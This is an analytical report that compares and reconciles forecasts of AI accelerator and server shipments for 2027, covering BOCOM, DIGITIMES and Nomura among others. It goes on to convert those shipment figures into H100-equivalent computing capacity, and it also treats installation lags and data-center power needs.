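The effect of export rules on world shipments depends on whether another buyer can take the machines. Suppose 3,000 of the 75,000 racks that Nomura expects in 2027 were going to data centers that mainly serve Chinese companies. If Nvidia sends them to other customers, the total stays at 75,000 and only the destinations change. If the US government grants licenses after a few months, shipments move to a later quarter, perhaps within the same year. If neither happens, the total falls by 4%.

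If export rules block a sale, Nvidia is more likely to find another buyer while its chips are scarce. 财联社 reports that Nvidia allocates supply partly according to whether customers have buildings and financing ready. A neocloud with an empty data center could therefore receive racks meant for Southeast Asia. If suitable buildings or power are scarcer than chips, the racks may sit in storage. Chinese companies would also have more reason to buy domestic chips, but Chinese chipmakers already have trouble producing enough.

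Nvidia's request that its partners hold some servers could affect server shipments before it affects Nvidia's revenue. Nvidia may already have recorded the sale of the chips in those servers, while a firm that counts servers as they leave the factory would not have counted them yet. If the hold lasts, system makers will probably order fewer chips for the region, and only then would it affect Nvidia's sales.

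## Why forecasts disagree and how they have fared

Forecasters who follow the same delays and shortages can still reach very different totals. In October 2026, DIGITIMES forecast shipments of 25.95 million AI accelerators in 2027. About three weeks earlier, the Hong Kong brokerage BOCOM International had forecast 34.51 million, a third more, in *科技行业* (2026).

### The DIGITIMES and BOCOM forecasts for 2027

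| | DIGITIMES, October 2026 | BOCOM, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All accelerators in 2027 | 25.95 million | 34.51 million, up from 29.05 million |
| Nvidia in 2026 | 7.70 million (implied) | 7.98 million (fiscal 2027) |
| Nvidia in 2027 | 9.10 million | 16.22 million (fiscal 2028) |
| Custom chips in 2027 | 15.26 million, including 8.01 million from Google | 10.79 million from Broadcom |
| AMD in 2027 | Not given | 1.53 million |
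| Chinese chips in 2027 | Not given | 5 million |

DIGITIMES counts "high-end cloud AI accelerators", which include Nvidia's and AMD's large GPUs, custom chips and Huawei's Ascend chips. Its *Strong Momentum expected for Data Center AI Chip Packaging in 2025-2030* (2025) uses a wider category that adds mid-range GPUs, CPUs for AI servers and networking chips. It puts 2024 shipments in this category at 30.5 million, about four times DIGITIMES's forecast of high-end accelerators for that year. BOCOM refers only to AI accelerators worldwide.

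DIGITIMES expects most of the growth in 2027 to come from custom chips, which would more than double and outnumber GPUs for the first time. Google's shipments would rise by 134% and Nvidia's by 18.2%. It cites AI agents as a source of demand, because they plan and call tools over many steps and so need more computing than a single answer. It also expects shortages of memory, substrates and circuit boards to hold back the most advanced products. Its public summary gives no prices.

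BOCOM starts from what chip companies' managers have said about 2027, and it states the prices it assumes. It assumes that the price of a Rubin falls from about $59,000 in 2026 to $49,000 in 2027, and that the price of AMD's MI400 falls from $32,400 to $29,900. It expects Broadcom to have $115 billion of AI revenue in fiscal 2027, 75% of it from custom chips, which works out to about $8,000 per chip.

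### Why they differ on Nvidia

The two forecasts for Nvidia are within 4% of each other in 2026 but 7.1 million chips apart in 2027. That gap is 83% of the difference between the two totals. A good explanation therefore has to involve something that affects the 2027 forecasts but barely affects those for 2026.

The difference between fiscal and calendar years explains little of the gap. Nvidia's fiscal 2028 runs from February 1, 2027 to January 30, 2028. Converting BOCOM's figure to calendar 2027, by replacing the last month with January 2027 at each fiscal year's average monthly rate, lowers it from 16.22 million to about 15.5 million and closes a tenth of the gap.

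Counting dies instead of packages doesn't explain the 2027 gap either. If only one of the forecasters counted dies, the 2026 figures would also differ by almost a factor of two. BOCOM would have to count packages in 2026 and dies in 2027, which its prices make very unlikely. If its $49,000 price were per die, the GPUs in a rack of 72 two-die packages would cost $7.1 million, while KeyBanc prices the whole rack at about $5 million.

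BOCOM's reliance on management guidance explains much more. On August 26, NVIDIA (2026) told investors to expect revenue growth of about 70% in fiscal 2028 and called this a "supply-constrained outlook". Its chief financial officer, Colette Kress, said revenue could double if supply allowed, according to Axios' *Nvidia projects 70% revenue growth in 2028* (2026). *Nvidia Expects Chip Sales to Double in 2027* (Duprey, 2026) reports that on September 17, ten days before BOCOM's note, Jensen Huang said chip sales in 2027 would roughly double. BOCOM writes that management expects GPU shipments to double, probably referring to this remark, although "sales" could mean dollars or chips. BOCOM's own forecast for Nvidia is also an almost exact doubling.

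DIGITIMES probably knew about the revenue guidance too. Its news site covered it in August (Chen, 2026, *Nvidia demand nearly doubles as supply meets only 70%*), seven weeks before its analyst forecast that chip shipments would grow by 18.2%. If revenue grows by 70% and shipments by 18.2%, revenue per chip has to rise by 44%.

BOCOM's forecast of 16.2 million Nvidia GPUs in fiscal 2028 seems too high for the revenue it expects. It forecasts data center revenue of $674.5 billion that year. If 84% of that is compute, roughly the share in recent years, compute revenue is $567 billion, or about $35,000 per GPU. But BOCOM expects more than half of the GPUs to be Rubins at $49,000 each. Even if only half are Rubins, the other half would have to sell for about $21,000 each, roughly half the current price of a Blackwell. If the other half sold for $40,000 each, the same revenue would cover only 12.7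 million GPUs. The same calculation for fiscal 2027 gives a reasonable average of $39,000, so the problem appears only in fiscal 2028, when BOCOM expects the count to double.

BOCOM may be counting cheaper Nvidia chips that DIGITIMES doesn't consider high-end. DIGITIMES expects fast growth in mid-range GPUs that use ordinary graphics memory instead of HBM. If Nvidia sold millions of these in 2027 and few in 2026, that would explain both the lower average price and the sudden gap. However, BOCOM's published summary doesn't mention such GPUs.

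The DIGITIMES forecast has the opposite problem. If Nvidia sells only 9.1 million GPUs, $567 billion of compute revenue comes to $62,000 per GPU. Nvidia might get that much if it sold nearly all of them in complete Rubin racks, but not if a large share were Blackwells.

### Whether suppliers could make 16 million Nvidia GPUs

BOCOM's forecast is hard to reconcile with the expected supply of memory. SemiAnalysis put HBM demand in 2026 at about 4.4 billion GB, and TrendForce expects shipments to grow by 50% to 60% in 2027. If suppliers meet the 2026 demand, they would ship 6.6 billion to 7 billion GB in 2027. At 288 GB each, 16.22 million Nvidia GPUs would use 4.7 billion GB, about two-thirds of the total. That would leave between 105 and 130 GB for each of BOCOM's other 18.3 million accelerators. DIGITIMES's forecast fits the expected supply much more easily, because it would leave around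 250 GB for each of the other chips.

It is less clear whether there will be enough packaging capacity. At Morgan Stanley's figures of eight Rubins or 14 B300s per wafer, 16.22 million GPUs split evenly between the two would need 1.59 million CoWoS wafers. Nomura expected Nvidia to get about 55% of TSMC's capacity in 2027, according to Wallstreetcn's *野村反驳“半导体见顶论”* (2026). Nomura expects TSMC to process 1.81 million wafers, so Nvidia would get about 1 million, enough for 10.1 million GPUs in the same mix, plus whatever other companies package for it.

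BOCOM expects more capacity than Nomura does. It raised its forecast of TSMC's capacity at the end of 2027 from 200,000 wafers per month to 220,000, and it expects world capacity to reach 290,000. If world capacity rises steadily to that level from about 200,000 at the end of 2026, packaging lines could process 2.9 million wafers in 2027, and Nvidia would need 54% of them. BOCOM's forecast is therefore possible if the equipment arrives on time and shortages of other parts don't slow the lines. Nomura and DIGITIMES both expect such shortages.

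In August, TrendForce forecast that the NVL72 racks shipped in 2027 would be worth more than $710 billion (*NVIDIA's AI Rack Transition Accelerates*, 2026). At $5 million each, that is roughly 142,000 racks with 10.2 million GPUs. Nomura expects only 75,000 racks, which would have to cost about $9.5 million each to reach the same value, so these two forecasts are no easier to reconcile than those of DIGITIMES and BOCOM.

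Most of these calculations give roughly 10 million to 13 million Nvidia GPUs in 2027, which is between the two forecasts and mostly nearer to DIGITIMES's. The results depend heavily on the product mix, because a Blackwell needs less packaging and sells for less than a Rubin. Nvidia could also ship more GPUs if each used less memory. The evidence is good enough to reject fiscal years and die counts as the main cause of the gap, but it can't rule out a difference in what the two forecasts cover.

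### Why agreement on the rest may be a coincidence

Without Nvidia, DIGITIMES's total is 16.9 million and BOCOM's is 18.3 million. Chinese chips could account for nearly all of that difference. In November, DIGITIMES's *2027年高階運算晶片封裝由台積電主導 日月光、艾克爾產能將擴增* (2026) kept its forecast at about 26 million accelerators and expected TSMC to package 85.8% of them, leaving 3.7 million for all other packaging companies combined. If TSMC packages none of the Chinese chips, DIGITIMES's total can include at most 3.7 million of them, compared with BOCOM's 5 million. BOCOM isn't necessarily using a wider definition, because Chinese shipments would also reach 5 million if they grew 136% in 2027, the rate DIGITIMES expects for Chinese vendors in 2026.

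BOCOM's figures for custom chips also look doubtful. BOCOM divides Broadcom's revenue by a price of about $8,000 per chip, while Epoch AI estimates that Google pays $12,000 for a TPU v7. At $12,000, the revenue BOCOM expects would buy 7.2 million chips instead of 10.8 million. On the other hand, BOCOM's total seems to leave too few chips for smaller suppliers. Nvidia, Broadcom, AMD and the Chinese vendors account for 33.5 million of the 34.51 million. That leaves about a million for everyone else, including Amazon, which had received 1.4 million Trainium2 chips by early 2026. Converting Nvidia's figure to the calendar year would raise the remainder to about 1.7 million, which still seems low.

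BOCOM's note also gives two totals for 2028, 52.34 million in its forecast and 50.47 million in a later calculation of CPU demand. The difference is under 4%, but it is a reason not to rely much on the last few digits of a forecast.

### What counts as an AI server

Forecasts of AI servers for 2027 also differ. Taiwan's Market Intelligence and Consulting Institute (MIC) expects 5.4 million, up from 4.6 million in 2026, according to the Taipei Times (2026). Lee (2026), in *AI computing power propels tech sector to US$30 trillion*, gives the growth rate as 17.8%. Nomura expects growth of 54%.

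| Forecaster | AI servers in 2026 | AI servers in 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| MIC, September 2026 | 4.6 million | 5.4 million |
| TrendForce, July 2026 | About 2.8 million | Not given |
| DIGITIMES, November 2026 | Not given | 4.65 million |

The TrendForce figure comes from *AI Server Industry Analysis-2Q26* (2026). MIC counts about 1.8 million more servers for the same year, so it must be using a much broader definition. A broad definition includes machines with cheaper accelerators and no HBM, which lowers the growth rate because these have grown more slowly. In July 2024, for example, DIGITIMES forecast that shipments would grow that year by 183% for high-end AI servers, 54% for "general" AI servers and 92% for the two combined.

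Suppose Nomura counts the same 2.8 million servers as TrendForce in 2026, and that number then grows by 54%. If the other 1.8 million servers in MIC's count don't grow, MIC's total would rise by 33%. For the total to rise by only 17.8%, the number of those other servers would have to fall by 40%. A wider definition could therefore explain more than half of the gap between the two growth rates, but probably not all of it.

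Timing could explain some of the remaining difference. MIC expects the AI boom to continue through 2028 and thinks it is unlikely to fade before 2030, while Nomura expects growth of only about 3% in 2028. Nomura's forecasts add up to 59% growth over two years, and MIC's would reach the same level if shipments grew by 35% in 2028.

Server and chip forecasts can also rank companies differently because the number of chips per server varies. In *2027年全球AI伺服器出貨將達465萬台 Google TPU伺服器佔比將破4成 超越NVIDIA* (2026), DIGITIMES expects TPU servers to make up more than 40% of the 4.65 million AI servers shipped in 2027 and to outnumber Nvidia's. DIGITIMES also expects Nvidia to ship more chips than Google. Eight million TPUs at four per server would fill 2 million servers, or 43% of the total. Nvidia could ship more chips in fewer servers if its servers hold more chips on average, since many have eight GPUs.

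### How earlier forecasts turned out

Without official totals, the best way to score an old forecast is often to compare it with the same firm's later estimate. These comparisons cover 2024 and 2026:

| Forecast | Forecast value | Later estimate | Later estimate compared with forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIGITIMES in 2023: high-end AI servers in 2024 | 337,000 | 639,000 | 90% higher |
| DIGITIMES in July 2024: the same | 564,000 | 639,000 | 13% higher |
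| TrendForce in July 2024: AI servers in 2024 | 1.67 million | About 1.73 million | 4% higher |
| TrendForce in March 2023: AI servers in 2026 | About 1.6 million | About 2.8 million | 74% higher |
| DIGITIMES in June 2025: high-end accelerators in 2026 | 13 million to 13.8 million | 15.8 million | 15% to 21% higher |

The forecast of 337,000 servers appears in Ho and Strom, *AI server shipments forecast to top 300,000 units in 2024*, and DIGITIMES gave the figure of 639,000 in January 2025. In June 2025, DIGITIMES expected high-end server shipments to rise 40% that year and pass 1 million. This implies an even higher 2024 total of more than 700,000. The first forecast was less than half of that, and the July 2024 forecast was about a fifth too low.

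TrendForce's *Global AI Server Demand Surge Expected to Drive 2024 Market Value* (2024) was much more accurate, but it was published when half the year was over. The table's later estimate for 2024 is calculated backward from 2.8 million in 2026, using growth of 30.5% in 2026 and 24% in 2025.

In March 2023, early in the boom that followed ChatGPT, TrendForce (2023) forecast that AI server shipments would grow by 10.8% a year from 2023 to 2027. Its later figures imply shipments of about 1.18 million in 2023, so growth at that rate would have given 1.6 million in 2026. TrendForce may have changed its definition of an AI server since making the forecast, but the error is so large that this is unlikely to explain most of it.

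DIGITIMES's record for accelerators is similar. In June 2024, it forecast shipments of 7.67 million for that year, with 46.7% from Nvidia and 33.1% from Google. A year later, it expected shipments to grow 38% to more than 10 million in 2025, which implies at least 7.25 million in 2024, close to its original forecast.

The forecast for 2026 was less accurate. In June 2025, DIGITIMES expected shipments to grow by nearly 30% in 2026. It thought a packaging shortage was relatively unlikely because it expected export controls to cut sales to China while TSMC, Amkor and China's SJ Semiconductor added capacity. It also expected Nvidia's growth to slow, so it put TSMC's capacity at only 88,000 wafers per month by the end of 2026. By mid-2026, estimates ranged from 120,000 to 140,000, and TSMC still couldn't package enough chips. DIGITIMES was right that capacity would expand, but it underestimated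 by how much and, more seriously, underestimated demand.

DIGITIMES's outlook for custom chips became outdated even faster. In September 2025, its *Tech Forum 2025* (2025) forecast that shipments would grow by 21% a year for high-end custom chips and 7% for GPUs from 2025 to 2029. Over the four years, that amounts to growth of 114% for custom chips and 31% for GPUs. Thirteen months later, DIGITIMES expected nearly as much growth in 2027 alone, with custom chip shipments rising by 111% and GPU shipments by about 25%.

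Other firms moved in the same direction. In January 2026, Counterpoint Research's *AI Server Compute ASIC Shipments to Triple by 2027* (2026) forecast that custom chip shipments would triple between 2024 and 2027. SMM (2026) reported that Counterpoint expected custom chips to overtake GPUs in 2028, with shipments of more than 15 million. DIGITIMES now expects custom chips to overtake GPUs and reach 15 million in 2027, a year earlier. Its 2027 forecast is 4.4 times its 2024 figure of 3.45 million in-house custom chips (Weng, *Google TPUs to achieve over 70% share*), although the two categories may differ slightly.

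Forecasts in dollars have also been too low. Deloitte's highest forecast for AI chip sales in 2027 was $400 billion (zhangxinyue, 2025, *Global AI Chip Market Projected to Hit US$400 Billion by 2027*). Deloitte's *semiconductor industry outlook* later forecast nearly $500 billion for 2026. TechInsights' *Narrative* (2026) moved the year it expected the market to pass $500 billion from 2029 to 2028. Financial analysts had expected Nvidia's revenue to grow by 44% in fiscal 2028, but in August 2026 the company forecast about 70% (Kyal, 2026, *Nvidia postQ*).

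But forecasts of a new product's first year have often been too high. Early in 2025, unnamed analysts cut their forecasts of that year's GB200 NVL72 shipments from 50,000–80,000 racks to 25,000–35,000, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analysts halve Nvidia Blackwell cabinet shipment forecasts for 2025*. Eighty thousand racks would have needed 5.8 million Blackwell packages, but by late October Nvidia had shipped only about 3 million in total, including those in other kinds of servers. Forecasts for Rubin in 2026 were also too high.

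When a new chip is late, older products can make up for it in the total, as Blackwell did for Rubin. The record is a reason to think totals for 2027 could turn out higher than forecast, but it gives much less support to high forecasts for a particular new chip.

These comparisons are too few and too closely related to show how large a typical error is. Most come from one period of unexpectedly strong demand, so a forecaster who raised every forecast because of them would overestimate shipments if demand fell.

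### Who benefits from a high forecast

BOCOM's note ends with buy ratings on Nvidia, Broadcom, TSMC, AMD, SK Hynix and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC. BOCOM argues that greater certainty about shipments could help AI chip stocks recover. Nomura also combined higher forecasts with buy ratings on nine Asian technology companies in its mid-2026 report, and it raised its price targets for all nine.

Brokers' analysts may be somewhat too optimistic because many of their clients already own these shares and because they need access to company managers, who may prefer favorable reports. But an unbiased analyst who expects more shipments should also expect higher profits and recommend the shares, so a high forecast paired with a buy recommendation isn't evidence of bias. So far, forecasts of the total market have mostly been too low.

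Market research firms have different customers. SemiAnalysis lists large cloud companies, chipmakers and investors among the clients of its *Accelerator Industry Model*. The cloud companies and chipmakers use it to plan their supply chains and study competitors, so an inflated forecast could cost them money. They know their own purchases or sales, so they can notice when the model gets those wrong. However, a small error in a well-known company's total is easier to catch than a large error in a Chinese chipmaker's.

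The people who leak information to analysts have interests too. Equipment makers gain from reports of large orders, while a customer negotiating prices may want its suppliers to think demand is weakening. Even an accurate leak can mislead, as the reports of CoWoS-S order cuts did in early 2025.

### When several forecasts share one source

One estimate can look like several when news sites repeat it. Tom's Hardware reported the cut to the 2025 rack forecasts using figures from DIGITIMES, which had quoted unnamed analysts. The two reports were therefore one piece of evidence, and outsiders could not check the analysts' methods.

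A firm's news and its research are also easy to confuse. DIGITIMES published Lee's article about MIC's forecast of 5.4 million AI servers. Less than three months later, DIGITIMES's own analysts forecast 4.65 million. Quoting both as DIGITIMES forecasts would wrongly suggest that the firm had cut its number by 14%.

Company guidance has a similar effect. After Nvidia's August call, every analyst who covers the company had the same new information, and many probably raised their forecasts because of it. Ten such increases would mostly reflect one opinion, Nvidia's. That opinion is valuable, since Nvidia knows its orders and supply contracts. A forecaster who relied on its guidance would have been slightly too cautious in the July and October quarters, when revenue beat guidance by about 6% and 7% respectively. But the next quarter is much easier to forecast than the next fiscal year.

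Analysts also have a reason to keep their forecasts close together, because one who is wrong alone may lose clients, without the excuse that others made the same mistake. According to Morningstar's *Nvidia earns upgrade as AI buildouts accelerate*, the firm's estimate of Nvidia's fiscal 2028 revenue before the company's August outlook was around $570 billion, almost the same as the average of other analysts, but Nvidia's guidance implied nearly $700 billion. A narrow range of forecasts can therefore be a poor guide to how uncertain the future is. The similar estimates don't show that anyone copied, because analysts who use the same public information should often reach similar answers.

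### Why the forecasts are still worth using

Forecasts made during the year they cover have mostly been fairly accurate, because by summer that year's output can no longer change much. Of the mid-2024 forecasts in this record, TrendForce's for AI servers and DIGITIMES's for accelerators came close to later estimates. DIGITIMES's forecast of high-end servers was about a fifth too low, but much closer than its forecast from the year before.

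DIGITIMES and BOCOM nearly agree on Nvidia's 2026 shipments, which is further support, but both published late in the year, when much of the outcome was already known. Some forecasts are also higher. Morgan Stanley's May figures imply 9.57 million, mostly because they include 2 million H200s. Without those, its forecast is 7.54 million, close to the other two.

Estimates of physical capacity can also be steadier than revenue forecasts. In mid-2026, Nomura expected TSMC to have capacity for 2 million CoWoS wafers in 2027 and to process 1.8 million. In November, its figures were 2 million and 1.81 million, as 杨 reported. Over the same months, Nomura raised its forecast of 2027 growth in AI server revenue from 76% to 143% because of prices and product mix.

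Morgan Stanley's forecast of Trainium2 production came closer to Amazon's own count than Epoch AI's later estimate did. The forecast relied on packaging allocations that would have been difficult to learn without contacts among suppliers. In this case, leaks from the supply chain were better evidence than satellite images of the data centers, although leaks can be incomplete or serve the interests of the people who share them.

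## From shipments to growth in computing capacity

Researchers who study AI progress want to know how much computing the shipped chips can do. The number of chips is a poor substitute, because one Nvidia B300 can perform as many operations per second as 17 of the H20s that Nvidia made for China. To get from shipments to computing capacity, a forecaster converts each chip model into a common unit, adds up the results and combines them with the chips that customers already have:

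capacity added = units × rating, summed over all chip models

capacity at year-end = capacity at the start + capacity added − capacity retired

### Converting chips to H100-equivalents

The most common unit is the H100-equivalent (H100e), which expresses a chip's computing power as a multiple of Nvidia's H100. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* defines the rating as a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second divided by the H100's, which is 1,979 trillion. The January 2026 version of Epoch AI's data implies these ratings:

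| Chip | H100e per chip |
|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 0.15 |
| Google TPU v5e | 0.20 |
| Nvidia A100 | 0.32 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 0.67 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 0.77 |
| Google TPU v6e | 0.93 |
| Nvidia H100 and H200 | 1.00 |
| AMD MI300X | 1.32 |
| Google TPU v7 | 2.33 |
| Nvidia B200 and B300 | 2.53 |

About 1.5 Trainium2s match one H100, according to You and colleagues. The 1.4 million Trainium2s that Amazon disclosed in February 2026 therefore equal about 930,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). Epoch's first estimate of 2.5 million chips would have come to 1.67 million H100e. The correction removed more than 700,000 H100e, only about 5% of the world total at the time.

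The ratings apply to packages, so a forecaster who multiplies them by a count of dies gets twice the true capacity. The 6 million Blackwells that Jensen Huang announced in October 2025 were dies. They made up 3 million packages, which at 2.53 H100e each provide about 7.6 million H100e. Multiplying 6 million by 2.53 gives 15.2 million, roughly the capacity of all the AI chips in the world at the time.

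### Better chips, not many more of them

Epoch's quarterly data show how little a unit count can reveal about computing capacity. These totals leave out Amazon, because Epoch later cut its estimates of Amazon's chips:

| | Third quarter of 2024 | Third quarter of 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips sold | 1.88 million | 2.13 million | 13% |
| Capacity added (H100e) | 1.23 million | 3.50 million | 2.9-fold |
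| Average H100e per chip | 0.65 | 1.65 | 2.5-fold |

The number of chips sold barely grew, but the computing capacity they added nearly tripled. Nvidia replaced most of its Hopper sales with Blackwell sales and almost stopped selling H20s. Google moved from the TPU v5e to the v6e, which is nearly five times as powerful.

A gain of that size is unusual. Performance per chip has grown by about 1.6 times a year since 2015, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. By contrast, when Broadcom's TPU shipments rose 65% in the third quarter of 2026, their total computing power doubled, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, so computing power per chip rose by only about 21%.

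### What the rating leaves out

An H200 has much more memory than an H100, but both count as one H100e. The B200 and B300 also have the same rating as each other, despite a 50% difference in memory. If Nvidia cuts the memory in Rubin Ultra, the chip's rating won't fall, even though customers may need more chips to run a large model.

Memory matters because a chip generating text often spends much of its time waiting for data. Large models also depend on networking, since they have to run on many chips at once and those chips have to exchange results. *The case for more fine-grained tracking of compute for AI* gives the example of Nvidia's Rubin CPX platform, which assigns one group of GPUs to the part of the work that needs the most memory and another to the part that needs the most arithmetic. Splitting the work this way makes better use of the chips without changing their peak speed.

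In November 2026, Epoch published an index of inference performance (how well hardware runs finished models) that accounts for memory and communication between chips. By this measure, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The average H100e therefore became almost 1.8 times as useful for running agents, an improvement that a forecast in H100e would not have captured.

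The choice of number format also affects the rating. Halving the number of bits roughly doubles a chip's speed, so a company that switches from 8-bit to 4-bit arithmetic can do more work on the same hardware, though its H100e total stays the same. Epoch thinks the format seldom changes the ranking of chips much, because most chips speed up by about the same factor.

Finally, H100e measures peak speed, which chips don't reach in practice. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) assumes that training runs achieve 40% of that peak. Raising this to 50% would increase the work done by as much as adding 25% more chips.

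### Why capacity and shipments grow at different rates

Each year's shipments add to the stock of chips that customers already have. Suppose the stock is 20 units, and shipments are 30 units in the first year and 45 in the second, a 1.5-fold increase. The stock grows 2.5-fold to 50 units in the first year, then 1.9-fold to 95 in the second. If shipments grow 1.5-fold again, the third year adds 67.5 units and the stock grows 1.7-fold. As long as shipments keep growing at this rate, the stock's annual growth keeps falling toward 1.5-fold.

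The world's actual figures follow a similar pattern. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that companies had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, that the stock had tripled that year and that additions were 2.7 times those of 2024. The earlier figures in this table follow from those three, and the last row assumes that additions grow 2.5-fold in 2026:

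| Year | Stock at start (million H100e) | Added | Stock at end | Growth of stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1.7 | 4.9 | 6.7 | 3.9-fold |
| 2025 | 6.7 | 13.3 | 20 | 3.0-fold |
| 2026 | 20 | 33 | 53 | 2.7-fold |

The stock of computing capacity can also grow more slowly than additions if it is large to begin with. In 2023, quarterly additions of AI computing capacity grew about sixfold, but an older Epoch AI dataset implies that the total computing power of Nvidia's installed chips grew only 1.7-fold that year, because customers already had many A100s and older chips.

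### How much retired chips matter

Epoch's sales data don't subtract retired chips, but for now this makes little difference. Scrapping every chip sold before 2024 would have made the stock at the end of 2025 only about 9% smaller. Customers have probably kept many of those chips, judging by the high rental prices for Hoppers.

Developers stop using chips to train leading models long before the chips wear out. Epoch found in March 2025 that, for chips since Nvidia's V100, the median time from a chip's release to the last leading model trained on it was 3.9 years. After that, a chip can still run models or train smaller ones.

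Retirement would matter much more if growth slowed. When the cumulative total of chips sold grows at a steady rate, the share that is more than four years old is:

share over four years old = 1 ÷ (annual growth factor)⁴

That share is under 3% at 2.5-fold growth, 20% at 1.5-fold growth and 41% at 1.25-fold growth. A forecast that runs into the 2030s therefore needs an assumption about how long chips last, although this matters little for a 2027 forecast.

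### Turning a unit forecast into a compute forecast

A compute forecast combines a unit forecast with an assumption about the average power of the chips:

growth in capacity added = growth in units × growth in H100e per chip

For example, DIGITIMES expects shipments of high-end accelerators to grow from 15.8 million in 2026 to 25.95 million in 2027. Suppose the average chip provides 2.1 H100e in 2026, which would make that year's additions about 33 million H100e, and 30% more in 2027. Additions then grow 1.64 × 1.3 = 2.1-fold, to about 71 million H100e. With a stock of 53 million at the start of 2027, different assumptions give these results:

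| Case | Added in 2027 (million H100e) | Stock at end of 2027 | Growth of stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original forecast | 71 | 124 | 2.3-fold |
| No gain in power per chip | 54 | 108 | 2.0-fold |
| 60% gain in power per chip | 87 | 140 | 2.6-fold |
| 20% fewer chips | 57 | 110 | 2.1-fold |
| All deliveries three months late | 48 | 101 | 1.9-fold |

A 20% cut in shipments makes the year-end stock only 11% smaller, because the cut doesn't affect chips that customers already have. A three-month delay makes the stock 19% smaller, because the last quarter's chips arrive in 2028 instead, and when shipments are growing this fast, those chips are about a third of the year's additions.

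The delay has a less lasting effect, though. By the end of March 2028, the stock reaches the 124 million H100e that the forecaster expected in December, while the chips lost to the cut may never arrive. A cut to a new product can have a much smaller effect than either case if an older chip replaces it, as Blackwell did for Rubin in 2026.

The assumption about computing power per chip is as important as the unit forecast. Raising the assumed gain from zero to 60% adds 32 million H100e to the stock, more than twice the effect of the 20% cut. Forecasters who agree on units can therefore still expect very different amounts of computing capacity.

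### Why Epoch AI's growth rates differ

Epoch has published several growth rates for AI computing capacity. The lowest and the highest are about a year apart in publication date, and they measure different things:

| Published | What is growing | Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | Installed computing power of Nvidia chips | From 2019 | 2.3-fold |
| January 2026 | Computing power sold per quarter, all major designers | From 2022 | 3.3-fold (90% interval 2.7 to 4.1) |
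| October 2026 | Computing power sold per quarter | From 2024 | About 2.5-fold |

The first figure is for a stock, and the other two are for additions. Epoch describes the 3.3-fold figure as growth in total available capacity, but it fitted the trend to quarterly sales, using a log-linear regression to find the constant growth rate that best matches the data. The first figure also covers only Nvidia, so it leaves out the rapid growth of Google's and Amazon's chips.

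Much of the remaining difference between these growth rates comes from the periods they cover. Nvidia's 2.3-fold average includes several years before the boom. In the same dataset, Nvidia's installed computing power grew 2.7-fold in 2024. The 3.3-fold figure includes 2023, when the H100 arrived just after ChatGPT and additions grew about sixfold. The latest figure starts after that surge. At the latest rate, additions double every nine months, compared with every seven months at the 3.3-fold rate.

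Epoch AI also sees signs that growth has slowed further since 2024, but the slowdown is not statistically significant. It may just reflect a pause between chip generations, because the data ended before Nvidia recorded its first Rubin revenue. The growth rate could rise again when Epoch adds those sales.

The 90% interval on the 3.3-fold annual growth figure, 2.7 to 4.1, is probably too narrow. Epoch calculated it from how closely the quarterly estimates fit a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so it doesn't account for the possibility that the estimates themselves are wrong. Even this interval leads to a wide range after two years, with additions growing about 7-fold at the low end and 17-fold at the high end.

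The totals also need a date. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* reported in January 2026 that global capacity had passed 15 million H100e. Epoch's estimate for the end of 2025 is higher, at about 20 million, partly because the January data left out most of Nvidia's and Google's fourth-quarter sales. Companies had also sold roughly 20 million AI chips by then. The two figures match by coincidence, because weak older chips offset the new Blackwells and brought the average to about one H100e per chip.

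Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* provides a check on the arithmetic. It counts 1.9 million GB200 and 1.5 million GB300 packages at the end of 2025 and puts them at about 40% of the world's computing power. At 2.53 H100e each, these packages total 8.6 million H100e, which implies a world total of about 21.5 million. This shows only that Epoch's figures are consistent with each other, not that they are right.

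### From delivery to use

Chips are counted as sold before they start running. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) assumes that they start running between half a quarter and two quarters after Nvidia records the sale, with a median of about one quarter. The evidence for this is thin. CoreWeave, a neocloud, said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by late 2025 it had cut that to weeks. But CoreWeave counts from when hardware is delivered to its data centers, while Nvidia may record the sale earlier, when the chips reach a server maker.

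Because sales are growing so fast, even a short lag between sale and operation means that much of the capacity sold is not yet running. Of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, about 16 million would have been running with a one-quarter lag and only 12 million with a two-quarter lag. Epoch estimates that 74% of the capacity Meta owned was in operation, with a range of 62% to 91%.

A constant lag between shipment and use lowers the level of usable capacity but barely changes its growth rate. The growth rate changes when the lag gets longer or shorter. In early 2025, overheating racks reportedly delayed many GB200 installations for months, so usable capacity grew more slowly than sales. Once companies fixed the problem, capacity could temporarily grow faster than sales.

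Applying an average lag to every chip can also underestimate how much computing capacity is running. Suppose two-thirds of chips wait a year and the other third start immediately, for an average wait of eight months. If sales have tripled the stock from 6.7 million H100e to 20 million in a year, 11.1 million are running. An eight-month lag would give only 9.6 million, because it leaves out recent chips that went straight into use.

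Long delays in installing chips eventually reduce sales. To secure supply, companies may buy chips they can't install yet, but few can afford to do so for long. Strong chip sales over several quarters are therefore some evidence that earlier installations were not badly delayed.

### Whether there is enough power

A chip's power rating covers only part of the electricity needed to run it. The chips in Epoch's January count would draw over 10 gigawatts on their own, but servers, networking and cooling roughly double that. The 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 would therefore need about 25 gigawatts if they were all running.

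The same method gives a rough estimate of the power future shipments will need. Based on Epoch's figures, a GB300 package draws about 2.2 kilowatts and a TPU v7 about 1.7 kilowatts, including its share of the server and other computing equipment. Nomura expects shipments of 75,000 NVL72 racks and 8.8 million TPUs in 2027. If these drew as much power as GB300 racks and TPU v7s, they would need about 27 gigawatts, or 35 gigawatts with another 30% for cooling and other building loads.

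Those chips could fill nearly all of the 37 gigawatts of planned AI data centers that Nomura counts as confirmed or on schedule. That would leave little room for chips shipped in 2028 unless developers confirm more sites. This supports Nomura's doubts about where the 2028 machines will go. But the estimate could easily be wrong by a third, because Rubin may need more power than the GB300, some chips will replace older ones at existing sites, and announced power capacity sometimes covers only the computing equipment.

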